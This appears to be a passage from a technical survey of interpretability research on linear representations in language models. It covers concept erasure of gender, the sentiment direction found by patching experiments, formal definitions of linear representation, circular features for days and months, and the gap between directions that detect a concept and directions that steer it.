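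Erasing part-of-speech information did far more damage to BERT's predictions than removing random directions, so BERT probably used something in the erased directions. Probes could also decode where phrases begin and end, but erasing that information did no harm. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from erasure (0.085). Erasing grammatical relations meant removing 738 of 768 directions, which would ruin most predictions whatever the directions contained, so the comparison with random removal is essential for that property.

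The removed directions might also have contained information that only correlates with the property. To check, Elazar and colleagues restored the erased labels to the model and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations had also removed other information.

Information erased at one layer may also be recoverable at later layers. After Elazar and colleagues removed parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers recovered much of the information. To address such problems, *LEACE* proposes "concept scrubbing", which erases a concept at every layer in turn.

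An informal experiment on the 48-layer version of GPT-2 shows how much the choice of direction matters. A linear classifier trained on activations halfway through the model distinguished sentences about women from sentences about men with 95% accuracy. After the experimenter projected out that classifier's direction, a new classifier still reached 90%, and the model's output barely changed. Projecting out a single direction from the adversarial method instead reduced a new classifier's accuracy to about 50% and changed the output much more. For example, after a prompt about a man called Ezra, the edited model sometimes continued with "she".

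GPT-2 may spread gender over many dimensions, so removing one can never have much effect. This fits the first result, as well as the finding that the experimenter had to remove more than five directions with nullspace projection before the model's behaviour changed. But it doesn't explain why removing one adversarial direction was enough to stop linear classifiers from detecting gender.

A better explanation is that the probe found the wrong direction. The cosine similarity between the probe's direction and the adversarial one was 0.6, compared with 0.71 for (1, −1) and (1, 0) in the example above. The probe's direction separated the classes cleanly, but the activations differed much more along the adversarial direction. In the two-number example, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.39, a newly trained classifier would reach 90% after the first projection, as in GPT-2.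 The experimenter eventually accepted this kind of explanation, which came from *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*.

A third possibility is that the adversarial direction also carried information unrelated to gender. In a smaller model, GPT-Neo, removing it damaged the output on every topic. A large change in output after removing a direction is therefore weak evidence that the model used it for gender, unless unrelated abilities survive.

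Fabien, a researcher at the auditing organisation SaferAI, ran a more precise test of directions on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Fabien took pairs such as "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is" and patched only the component of the model's activations along the gender direction from one sentence into the other. If the direction captured gender, the model's prediction should switch. Directions from ordinary probes mostly failed, while the adversarial direction worked fairly well. A direction trained to make patching succeed did slightly better and transferred from English to French.

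Fabien later became less enthusiastic about the trained direction. Removing it worked much less well on ordinary web text with the pronouns and names swapped, though removing the difference of means still worked reasonably well there. Removing the gender direction also did not consistently reduce bias on standard benchmarks. A direction can therefore control a model's pronouns without accounting for everything the model does with gender.

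Erasure experiments are therefore better at showing that a model uses an attribute than at ruling that out. If predictions change in the expected way, and more than they do after removing random directions, the model probably used something in the erased directions, though it may have been a close correlate of the attribute. If predictions don't change, the model may still have used the attribute through another direction, another layer or a nonlinear pattern.

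### Beyond linear erasure

Nonlinear methods are designed to close the last of these gaps. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) uses a projection that makes the whole distribution of vectors similar across classes, not just their means. The projection almost completely erased gender from GloVe vectors, but the strongest erasure required keeping only a few dimensions.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train a pair of networks instead. An encoder turns an activation x into a code z, and a decoder reconstructs x from z and the gender label c. Training minimises

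reconstruction error + λ × (statistical dependence between z and c).

The first term encourages the code to keep everything the label does not supply, and the second penalises any information about gender in the code. Simai and colleagues prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of gender, then the code has lost only information about gender. The proof assumes that everything else in the original activation is independent of gender. In real biographies, gender and profession are related, so perfect erasure also removes some information about profession.

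For BERT's representations of the biographies, networks with five hidden layers could recover gender from the codes only about 56% of the time, close to the 53.7% they would get by always guessing "male". Profession could still be recovered 74% of the time. Similar experiments on race used dialect in tweets as a proxy. A direct test for dependence found none in samples of 1,000 but found some in at least half the trials with samples of 5,000, so a little information remained.

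The decoder can also steer activations when given a gender label different from the original. Simai and colleagues tried this on the final activations of Llama-2-7B as it continued biographies, and compared it with three simpler methods. Mean matching moves one gender's average activation onto the other's, activation addition adds a fixed vector, and MiMiC matches both means and covariances. They then trained new probes to recover the person's original gender and profession from the steered activations.

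| Method | Original gender recovered | Profession recovered | Next word favours the new gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 78.1% | 56.2% | – |
| Mean matching | 93.8% | 56.2% | 81.4% |
| Activation addition | 99.3% | 56.2% | 92.6% |
| MiMiC | 89.1% | 54.4% | 90.2% |
| Simai and colleagues | 63.3% | 49.5% | 99.2% |

The three simpler methods usually changed which gender the model's next-word prediction favoured, but they made the original gender easier to recover. This is probably because the edits depended on the original gender and so left a trace of it. Adding the same vector to every activation could not make gender easier to recover, because a newly trained probe would need only a different threshold. The new method removed much more of the original gender but lost some information about profession. When Simai and colleagues applied it at every word, the text became much less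 fluent, so for longer passages they added only the difference between the two decoded versions to the original activation.

Erasure can also worsen the behaviour it targets. In *Fair on the Surface?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) asked language models to recommend ten films or books to a user with a given history. The prompts came in pairs that differed only in whether they described the user as a woman or a man. They scored how much the two lists diverged, giving most weight to the top ranks. Then, while the model read the prompt, they projected out the difference of means between the two genders in the five layers where the genders differed most.

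| Model and task | Internal difference, before → after | Divergence of lists, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, books | 0.00324 → 0.00194 | 0.381 → 0.588 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, films | 0.00683 → 0.00092 | 0.400 → 0.499 |
| Qwen3-32B, films | 0.00108 → 0.00014 | 0.359 → 0.764 |

The activations for the two genders became more alike in all three cases, but the recommendations became more different. Lu and colleagues give similar figures for three more cases, but those are estimates.

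If the model could still use gender information from other layers or directions, that would explain why the lists failed to converge, but not why their divergence more than doubled in the largest model. Lu and colleagues suggest that the edit made the model's recommendations unstable, in which case small remaining differences between prompts could produce very different lists. Applying the same edit to two prompts that differ only in a neutral word would test this. If their recommendations also drifted apart, the increase would reflect general disruption and reveal little about how the model uses gender.

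## The sentiment direction in transformer language models, 2023 to 2024

The sentiment neuron of 2017 was a single number in a recurrent network. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues looked instead for a sentiment direction in transformers. Their revised version, *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (2024), repeated several of the experiments on more models. Most of the work used GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of open models with 85 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Those models were small even in 2023, and studies since 2025 have examined positive and negative emotion in larger ones.

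### Toy reviews, mood stories and real reviews

The simplest test material was a templated film review for the model to continue with the next word, such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". Tigges and colleagues filled the template with an adjective and a verb of matching sentiment, drawn from a pool of 85 adjectives and eight verbs. They used 55 of the adjectives to find directions and kept 30 for testing. Because a positive and a negative review differ in only these two words, every activation in one has an exact counterpart in the other.

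A second template was a short story about two people with opposite attitudes to parties. For example, John loves parties and joins them whenever possible, while Anne hates and avoids them. Both are then invited to a gala, and the story ends with "John feels very" or "Anne feels very". The model should prefer "excited" for John and "nervous" for Anne. Because every story contains both attitudes, the overall tone of the text doesn't indicate the right word, and the model has to keep track of how each person feels.

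For real text, Tigges and colleagues used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of 10,662 sentences from film reviews in which people had labelled the sentiment of every phrase. They also used ordinary web pages and longer reviews from IMDB.

### Three ways to find the direction

Each method started from the residual stream activations at the adjective, one per training review. Two-means clustering is the k-means algorithm that Gonen and Goldberg applied to word vectors, with two groups. It alternates between assigning each activation to the nearer of two centres and moving each centre to the average of its group, until the groups stop changing. The direction is one centre minus the other. Because the algorithm uses no labels, it finds sentiment only if the activations divide mainly by sentiment.

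In layers 1 to 9 of the smallest GPT-2 model, clusters fitted to the training adjectives correctly classified the sentiment of every test adjective and verb. In the same layers, accuracy was lower, between 55% and 84%, for adverbs in a different template about a traveller walking to a destination.

The second method was logistic regression, which does use the labels. Its direction is the probe's list of weights, scaled to length 1.

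The third, distributed alignment search, also uses the model's output. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, developed it to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. They illustrate the problem with a tiny network that computes "p and q", where 1 means true and 0 means false. It has two hidden numbers,

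h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q,

and it answers "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8.

Suppose the input p = 0 and q = 1 gives (−0.34, 0.94), and the aim is to change only p by copying part of the result for p = 1 and q = 1, which is (0.60, 1.28). Copying h₁ alone makes the sum 1.54, so the network still outputs "false". Copying the component along (0.94, 0.34) makes the sum 1.88, and the output becomes "true". The network keeps p separate from q along a direction, not in a single number.

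Distributed alignment search finds such directions automatically. It rotates the axes of the activation space, swaps some of the rotated coordinates between two runs of the network, rotates back, and finishes the computation. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation until the outputs match those the algorithm would give after the same swap.

Geiger and colleagues used the method to study relations as well as single properties. They trained a small network to take four items, w, x, y and z, and determine whether "w equals x" has the same truth value as "y equals z". The network represented each equality as a separate variable, which they could not break down into representations of the two items. In a language model trained to determine whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal", the apparent representation of entailment was actually the identities of the two words stored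 together. A network can therefore use a relation correctly without representing it separately.

To find a sentiment direction, Tigges and colleagues searched for a single direction d. They paired positive reviews with negative ones, copied the component along d from one to the other, and looked at the model's logits, the scores it gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. Training adjusted d to maximise the average of

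logit of the answer that fits the review copied from − logit of the opposite answer.

Two-means and logistic regression choose a direction that separates activations. Alignment search chooses one that changes the answer.

The revised version gives the cosine similarity between the resulting directions in the first layer of five models:

| Model | Alignment search and two-means | Alignment search and logistic regression | Two-means and logistic regression |
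|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Pythia-2.8b | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Qwen-1.8B | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| StableLM-3B | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

A random direction never had a similarity above 0.05 with any of the directions the methods found. Tigges and colleagues concluded that the methods give noisy approximations of the same direction. This conclusion fits GPT-2 and Pythia well, but in StableLM two of the directions are 73 degrees apart.

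In Gemma the three directions are about 57 to 63 degrees apart, yet all of them detect sentiment. Tigges and colleagues took the tokens in web text that scored in the top and bottom 0.1% on each direction and compared their scores with GPT-4's classification of each token as positive or negative. Agreement was between 89% and 93% for all three. Sentiment in Gemma may therefore occupy more than one dimension, or the methods for finding the directions may differ in how they handle variation unrelated to sentiment.

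### Patching along one direction

Tigges and colleagues tested causal use with what they call directional patching. Let h be an activation in the run they want to change, h′ its counterpart in the other run, and d a direction of length 1. The patched activation is

new h = h − (h·d)d + (h′·d)d.

Everything perpendicular to d stays as it was.

They measured the result in two ways. The logit difference is the average logit of positive completions, such as "great" and "amazing", minus that of negative ones, such as "terrible" and "awful". They scored each patch by how far it moved this difference towards its value in the other run:

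score = (patched − unpatched) / (other run − unpatched).

The flip rate is the share of cases in which the logit difference changes sign. If the difference is −3 for a negative review and +3 for its positive counterpart, a patch that moves it from −3 to +1 closes 67% of the gap and counts as a flip, while a patch that moves it only to −1 closes 33% and doesn't count.

On the treebank, they paired phrases of equal token length, added "Review Sentiment:" after each, and compared the logits of "Positive" and "Negative". They kept only phrases that Pythia-1.4b classified correctly, which left 460 pairs. The directions still came from the adjectives in the toy reviews. The table gives the best layer for each method in Pythia-1.4b, with the difference of means taken from the 2023 version.

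| Direction | Toy reviews: score | Toy reviews: flips | Treebank: score | Treebank: flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment search | 109.8% | 100.0% | 47.0% | 53.5% |
| Difference of means | 73.9% | 81.8% | 27.5% | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression | 71.1% | 86.4% | 30.8% | 16.8% |
| Two-means | 67.2% | 72.7% | 22.1% | 14.8% |
| Random | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

On the toy reviews, every method found a direction that usually reversed the model's answer, even though the test adjectives were new. The differences between methods are less certain because the test may have contained only 22 cases. All the toy flip rates are multiples of 1/22, and with 22 cases, a single case would change the rate by 4.5 percentage points.

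A sentiment direction learned from a few dozen adjectives in one template flipped 53.5% of the model's answers on real text, while a random direction flipped only 0.6%. The learned direction therefore has substantial but far from complete control over how the model classifies sentences outside that template. The other methods kept only about a fifth of the flip rates they had on the toy data.

In a toy review, the patch replaces one adjective's sentiment with another's. But two treebank phrases of equal length may have their emotional words in different places, or spread the sentiment over a whole clause, so the patch may copy a neutral word's score onto an emotional word. The final question also differed between the two tests. The drop could mean that sentiment in real text uses additional directions, or that patching token by token is a poor way to swap the tone of two unrelated phrases,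 and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

A flip also requires a large shift. On the treebank, logistic regression moved the logit difference by 30.8% on average but flipped only 16.8% of answers. Many of its patches presumably moved the logit difference in the right direction, but less than halfway.

Letting alignment search use three dimensions instead of one barely changed the toy score and reduced treebank flips from 53.5% to 39.4%. The extra dimensions seem to have fitted details of the toy template. Tigges and colleagues took this as support for a single dimension of sentiment shared across tasks, but suspected that it could be split into more specific kinds of sentiment.

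They also asked whether they had found one direction running from negative to positive or the difference between two directions, one for positive and one for negative. They argue that the answer depends partly on the choice of axes. Suppose positive words are at (1, 1), negative words at (1, −1) and neutral words at (0, 0). The same plane can be described with one direction for positive words and another for negative words, or with one axis for how emotionally charged a word is and another for whether it is positive or negative.

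### When one direction does more than the whole activation

Alignment search selects directions by their effect on the output, so it can find one that changes the output through a route the network does not normally use. The simpler methods largely avoid this problem. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) gives the example of a network with three hidden units. The input changes the first and third, and the output depends on the second and third, so only the third connects input to output. Yet patching along an equal mixture of the first and second has the same effect as patching the third. The first unit differs between inputs, and patching along the mixed direction transfers part of that difference to the second unit, which the input never changes.

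The paper recommends removing the part of a direction that doesn't affect the output and patching again. In the example, this leaves only the second unit, which has the same value in both runs. The patch would therefore do nothing, which would reveal the problem.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, found that the code behind the 109.8% score patches the direction at every token of a layer. Replacing the entire activation at every token would reproduce the other run exactly and score 100%, so patching one direction appeared to have a larger effect than patching the whole activation that contains it.

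Copying one component of an activation can change the output more than copying the whole activation if the rest of the activation has the opposite effect. Suppose the activations for two inputs differ by (1, 0) at some layer, and the output is the sum of the activation's two numbers. Copying the whole activation raises the output by 1. Copying only the component along (0.92, 0.38) adds (0.85, 0.35) and raises the output by about 1.2. The extra effect comes from changing the second number, which is the same for both inputs.

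Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the sentiment experiment and got 114.7% for Pythia-1.4b, with a 95% interval from 85.0% to 137.4%, so the original score may have exceeded 100% by chance. Scores across seven models ranged from 79.0% to 198.8%. No model's interval was entirely above 100%, although Pythia-410m's would have been without a correction for the small sample.

These results do not show that the sentiment direction is an illusion. The direction found by difference of means still flipped 81.8% of the toy answers, even though the method does not select for any effect on the output. Difference of means also gives a more cautious estimate of how much of the model's own processing runs along a single direction, and on the treebank this estimate is much lower than the one from alignment search.

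### Negation

To see whether the sentiment direction responds to context, Tigges and colleagues wrote 27 prompts with a negated emotional word, like "You never fail. Don't doubt it." They measured the word's position along the sentiment direction after the first and tenth layers of GPT-2 small.

| Direction | Prompts in which the sign reversed | Median size after reversal, relative to the start |
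|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 100% | 86% |
| Alignment search | 96% | 107% |
| Two-means | 96% | 69% |
| Difference of means | 89% | 45% |
| First principal component | 78% | 44% |

Early layers thus represent "doubt" as negative, while later layers represent "don't doubt" as reassuring. Running the model on the same words without the negation would show how much of this change depends on the negation and how much happens to any word between those layers.

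Evidence from individual parts of the model supports the first explanation. One neuron in layer 3 responds to "hesitate" after a negation. An attention head in layer 1, which feeds into that neuron, attends from "hesitate" to the preceding word if that word is "not", but doesn't if it is "always". These are single examples, but they show one way a model could revise a word's sentiment.

### Sentiment at commas and names

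The model predicts the next word at the last token, so information about sentiment has to get there from the emotional words. Tigges and colleagues found that the last token gets some of this information by attending directly to those words, but that the models also collect sentiment at tokens with no emotional meaning of their own. They call this second mechanism the summarization motif.

The researchers traced the toy review task in GPT-2 small to nine attention heads. Some copy sentiment from the adjective and verb to the second occurrence of "movie", and later heads copy it from there to the end of the prompt. Others copy it to the end directly from the adjective and verb. Patching these heads' whole input activation at the adjective and verb flipped 97% of answers, while patching only the sentiment direction flipped 58.3%.

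The mood stories require a model to keep track of more information, and Pythia-2.8b was the smallest model that could complete them. In that model, information reached the last token in more steps. Attention heads at the repeated name and at "feels" drew mainly on the comma after the clause about that person, and the last token then drew on the name and "feels".

Tigges and colleagues measured how much information about a character's preference passes through punctuation. Attention has patterns, which determine how much each token contributes, and value vectors, which hold what it contributes. The researchers kept the patterns fixed, so that the model's attention could not shift to other tokens, and swapped the value vectors between stories with opposite preferences. Swapping them at phrases such as "John loves parties" reduced the logit difference by 38%. Swapping them only at the commas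 and full stops reduced it by about as much, 37%, and swapping all of them reduced it by 75%.

Six other models, from the Pythia, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families, showed the same pattern, but the size of the reductions varied widely. Punctuation alone accounted for a reduction of 36% in Qwen-7b and 100% in Mistral-7b. In Qwen-7b, the reductions from phrases and punctuation add up to 68%, less than half of the 145% from swapping everything. Much of the information must therefore be carried by other tokens or depend on several tokens changing together.

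Tigges and colleagues found that the model relied more on punctuation as they inserted more irrelevant text, such as sentences about hats and bicycle rides, after each statement of preference. With nothing inserted, the effect of the full stops was 0.29 times that of the phrases before them. The ratio rose to 0.63 with 10 extra tokens, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22. They suggest that summaries at punctuation marks may become more important in models that handle longer texts, but 22 tokens is a very short distance for a current model.

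They then looked for the same thing in real reviews. They took sentences from the treebank that contained at least one comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%, compared with 50% for guessing. To remove sentiment, they took the direction found by alignment search and set each activation's component along it to the average.

| What they replaced with an average | Accuracy afterwards | Fall in logit difference |
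|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction, all tokens and layers | 62% | 71% |
| Sentiment direction, commas only | 82% | 18% |
| Entire activation, commas only | 81% | 17% |
| Random directions, all tokens and layers | over 99% | under 1% |

Removing one direction thus eliminated about three quarters of the model's advantage over guessing. On longer IMDB reviews, the same intervention cut accuracy from 100% to 57%. The remaining advantage over guessing shows that the model has some other, weak source of information about sentiment.

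Removing the sentiment direction from the model's activations at the commas hurt performance on this task as much as removing those activations entirely, so nearly all the information the task needed from the commas lay along that direction.

Tigges and colleagues conclude that nearly half of the direction's contribution to accuracy passes through commas (18 of 38 points, or 47%). Measured by logit difference, the share is only about a quarter (18% out of 71%). Accuracy changes only when a case crosses the line between positive and negative, so it can exaggerate a modest shift when many cases are close to that line. Both shares are strikingly large for a punctuation mark, particularly as the researchers did not select sentences whose commas came at the end of emotional phrases.

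### Choosing the token to probe

A probe that fails at one token and layer is weak evidence that a model does not represent an attribute at all, even if the token is the word that expresses the attribute. In these models, a probe at "doubt" would mostly detect the tone of the word in an early layer and the tone of the phrase in a later one. The models would represent John's feelings about parties partly at a comma and partly at the next mention of his name.

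Sentiment directions from the toy reviews transferred best to the treebank in layers near the middle of the model, which suggests that sentiment is less tied to particular words there than in the early or late layers.

A model could also store its assessment of another party at tokens other than the words that describe that party. If a prompt introduces "a second copy of this model, assigned to review your work", the tokens worth testing include "copy", the punctuation that ends the description, every later mention of the reviewer, and the last token before the model replies. A researcher who tests many tokens and layers has to select the best probe on one set of prompts and report its results on another, because the best of several hundred probes will look good by chance.

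Patching can narrow the search if it replaces whole activations. On a toy review in Qwen2.5-0.5B, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that replacing the entire activation at the verb in layer 10 moved the answer by only 9% of the full difference between the two reviews. Patching along a direction learned by alignment search at the same place moved it by 86%. The learned direction would make the verb in that layer look like a main store of sentiment, although the model was passing very little through it. The evidence about commas does not have this problem, because replacing the entire activation at the commas lowered accuracy as much as removing the learned direction did.

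## Formal definitions of linear representation and their tests, 2023 to 2026

By 2023, researchers were using "direction" for the difference between two word vectors, for the weights of a probe and for the vector they added to steer a model. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) formally defined all three and proved when they agree.

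### Counterfactual pairs and three senses of "linear"

Their definitions concern a model's last step. The model has an output vector u(word) for every word in its vocabulary, and the word's logit is the dot product of that vector with the final activation h, written h·u(word). The word's probability is proportional to e raised to its logit.

Park and colleagues define a concept as something about the next word that can change while everything else stays the same. They call pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen", its counterfactual pairs. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely regardless of the other. Gender and language are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination. The concepts English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not separable, because no word can be both French and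 Russian.

Gender is linear in the subspace sense if queen − king, woman − man and all similar differences point the same way. It is linear in the measurement sense if a weighted sum of the activation's components gives the log-odds of a female word. It is linear in the intervention sense if adding some vector to the activation changes the gender of the next word without changing any separable concept.

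The subspace sense implies the measurement sense. If the next word is either "king" or "queen", then

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h·(u(queen) − u(king)).

If the difference on the right is a positive multiple of a gender direction g, the log-odds are the same multiple of h·g, so a probe can use g as its weights. A trained probe can have different weights. For example, if French texts were disproportionately about men, a trained probe might treat French as evidence of a man, while a probe using g would not.

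Steering adds a vector v to h, which changes each word's logit by v·u(word). To change gender without changing language, v·g must be positive and v·f must be zero, where g is the gender direction and f is the direction from English to French. So g can serve as v only if it is perpendicular to f.

### The causal inner product

Suppose the output vectors are king (0,0), queen (1,0), roi (1,1) and reine (2,1). Then g, which is queen minus king, is (1,0), and f, which is roi minus king, is (1,1). The two are 45 degrees apart. Adding g to an activation raises the logits of both "queen" and "roi" by 1 relative to "king", so it also makes French more likely. Adding (1,−1) instead raises "queen" by 1 relative to "king" without changing the difference between "roi" and "king".

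Training does nothing to fix the angle between g and f. If someone replaced every u with Au and every h with (Aᵀ)⁻¹h, for any invertible matrix A, every logit would stay the same while the angles changed. Park and colleagues therefore looked for a way of measuring angles that makes separable concepts perpendicular. They assumed that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing its language reveals almost nothing about its gender, and likewise for other separable concepts. This narrows the options to a family of inner products, from which they chose the simplest:

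⟨u, u′⟩ = uᵀ Σ⁻¹ u′.

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the output vectors across the vocabulary, and ⟨·,·⟩ is called the causal inner product. For the four words above, Σ⁻¹ has rows (4,−4) and (−4,8), which makes ⟨g, f⟩ zero. Multiplying the probe g by Σ⁻¹ gives a steering vector, (4,−4), which is a multiple of (1,−1). The theory thus unifies probing and steering only after a change of coordinates. In the model's original coordinates, the probe direction for gender usually differs from the steering direction.

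### Results for gender

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model. Gender had only 11 word pairs because both words had to be single tokens, which ruled out "princess" (split into "prin" and "cess"). They estimated the gender direction from ten pairs at a time and checked whether the difference between the words in the eleventh pointed the same way. The held-out pairs aligned with the estimated direction much better than random word pairs did. Only the relation between a thing and its part, as in "bus" and "seats", clearly failed the test.

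The intervention test used 15 unfinished sentences for which the model's most likely next word was "king". Adding multiples of Σ⁻¹g made "queen" more likely relative to "king" but barely changed the relative likelihood of "king" and "King". After "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely word, and at larger multiples "king" fell out of the top five. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the most likely word became "woman", so the edit changed the gender but did not always produce the female counterpart of "king".

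The experiments also found that most pairs of separable concepts were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this happens almost everywhere, including where it should not. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ in effect gives the vocabulary equal spread in all 4,096 dimensions, and two random directions in such a space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016. Near-perpendicularity is therefore weak evidence that the geometry reflects meaning. The evidence from the held-out gender pairs and the "king" interventions does not depend on near-perpendicularity.

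The theory covers only the final activation, whereas most probes for social attributes read the middle layers. It also requires suitable pairs of words, and gender has unusually many. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that no pair of words captures truthfulness, and that one pair can fit several concepts. For example, Park and colleagues used "bad" and "terrible" as a common word and a rarer synonym, but "terrible" is also more negative. Other concepts have no opposite, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) gives the example of a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extended the definitions to concepts without natural opposites, such as whether a word refers to an animal.

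*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. Suppose two models count as equivalent whenever an invertible matrix converts one's activations into the other's. If a linear probe can decode gender in one model, a linear probe can also decode it in the other, but the gender and language directions may be perpendicular in only one of them, because the matrix can change the angle.

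### Why training might produce directions

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, offer the leading explanation of why these directions arise. In their simplified picture of language, a word is a list of yes-or-no concepts, such as royal and female. A context determines some of these concepts but not others. For example, after "The ruler of a kingdom is a", the next word must be royal but may or may not be female.

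Their first argument concerns contexts that leave gender open. Suppose that in all of them, the odds of "queen" against "king" equal the odds of "woman" against "man". Then for every such context,

h·(queen − king) = h·(woman − man),

so the two differences are identical in every direction that these contexts occupy. The assumption holds if concepts are independent of one another. It is a strong one, since the odds of a female word are presumably different after a mention of nursing than after a mention of mining. Jiang and colleagues themselves consider it too strict for real language.

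Their second argument concerns contexts that settle gender. After a sentence about a woman, the model must give "king" a much lower probability than "queen". The ratio of the two probabilities approaches zero only as h·(queen − king) grows without limit, so training keeps lengthening the vector queen − king. As in a logistic regression with almost no penalty, the vector also turns towards the direction with the widest gap between the classes, here female and male contexts. The classes are the same for "woman" and "man", so woman − man converges on the same direction as queen − king.

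The proof covers only the part of the training problem in which contexts determine a single concept. It assumes either that the activations are fixed or that the relevant vectors start out perpendicular and equally long, and its result applies in the limit of infinite training. Simulations suggest that the conclusion also holds under looser conditions. Jiang and colleagues trained small models on three to seven concepts with randomly chosen dependencies, so the independence assumption generally failed. The output differences for a given concept still had average cosine similarities between 0.97 and 1.

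In Llama-2, the average difference between French and Spanish versions of the same sentences aligned more closely with French-Spanish word pairs than with unrelated pairs, but much less closely than in the simulations. One reason the paper gives is that abstract concepts may need more than one dimension.

*I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) derives a linear property of activations from next-word prediction without assuming that concepts have only two values. According to a 2024 theorem described in *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory, if models assign the same probabilities to every text, then under certain conditions a linear property holds either in all of them or in none. The training method could then affect linearity only through the probabilities the model learns.

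### Days of the week on a circle

Some concepts need more than one dimension. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that do not break down into simpler ones. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into roughly independent parts or into parts that rarely occur together. Latitude and longitude form a two-dimensional feature, but it is reducible because it splits into two roughly independent numbers. Dog breeds are also reducible, because a word rarely refers to two breeds at once and each breed can have its own direction.

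They searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. After grouping similar dictionary vectors, they found that the days of the week formed a circle, in order, and so did the months. If Monday is day 0, day k lies roughly at

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)).

The first number alone cannot identify the day, because Tuesday and Sunday have the same value, 0.62.

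To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They moved the activation for "Monday" to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 also has a circle but got only 8 of 49 weekday questions right, compared with 31 for Mistral 7B and 29 for Llama 3 8B, so having the circle isn't sufficient for doing the task.

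The circle also does not show how a model calculates the answer. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B works out what month is six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same 28 neurons that it uses for ordinary sums, and later converts 14 into February, rather than moving halfway round the circle. When Feucht and colleagues patched the relevant part of an activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they patched from months into sums, it gave the predicted total in over 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high. These findings are compatible with those of Engels and colleagues, who edited the token that names the starting day, where the circle represents which day it is. Feucht and colleagues examined the last token, where the model does the addition.

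Circular features are still linear in a broader sense, since each of their two coordinates is a weighted sum of the activation's entries. Saturday and Sunday are neighbours on the circle of weekdays, so a straight line can separate them from the other five days, and a linear probe could distinguish weekends from weekdays perfectly. An accurate probe for a two-way distinction therefore does not show that the underlying feature has only one dimension. For sentiment, patching experiments by Tigges and colleagues offer some evidence that one dimension is enough.

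### The best detector and the best lever

Experiments on true and false statements had already found that the best direction for measuring a concept may not be the best for changing it. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, made models treat false statements as true, and true ones as false, by shifting activations along candidate truth directions. The difference of means, which they call mass-mean probing, had a larger causal effect than the directions of trained probes. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), however, logistic regression and a similar linear classifier identified true statements more accurately than the difference of means did.

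Sadeghi and Becker placed the two kinds of direction on one scale. With δ for the difference of means and Σ now for the covariance within each class, they tested directions of the form

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ δ, scaled to length 1.

When λ is small, w gives more weight to directions in which the members of each class vary little, which helps detection. As λ grows, w approaches δ. For the earlier example of an activation (a + n, n), with noise n of variance 1, w is proportional to (1 + λ, −1), so increasing λ moves it from the best probe, (1, −1), towards the difference of means, (1, 0).

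Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness and sentiment at ten depths in each of three models. In 59 of the 60 combinations, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for probing was. For sentiment, an intermediate direction had a 27% to 56% stronger steering effect than the difference of means itself, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts used for probing and steering matched.

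They also used a linear map fitted to neutral text to transfer directions from one model to another. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the target model's above-chance performance. In 11 of 12 pairs of models, the difference of means kept a smaller share of its steering effect than the probes kept of their performance, although nine of the pairs were inconclusive by criteria the researchers set in advance. The directions that detect an attribute may therefore be more similar across models than the directions that change it.

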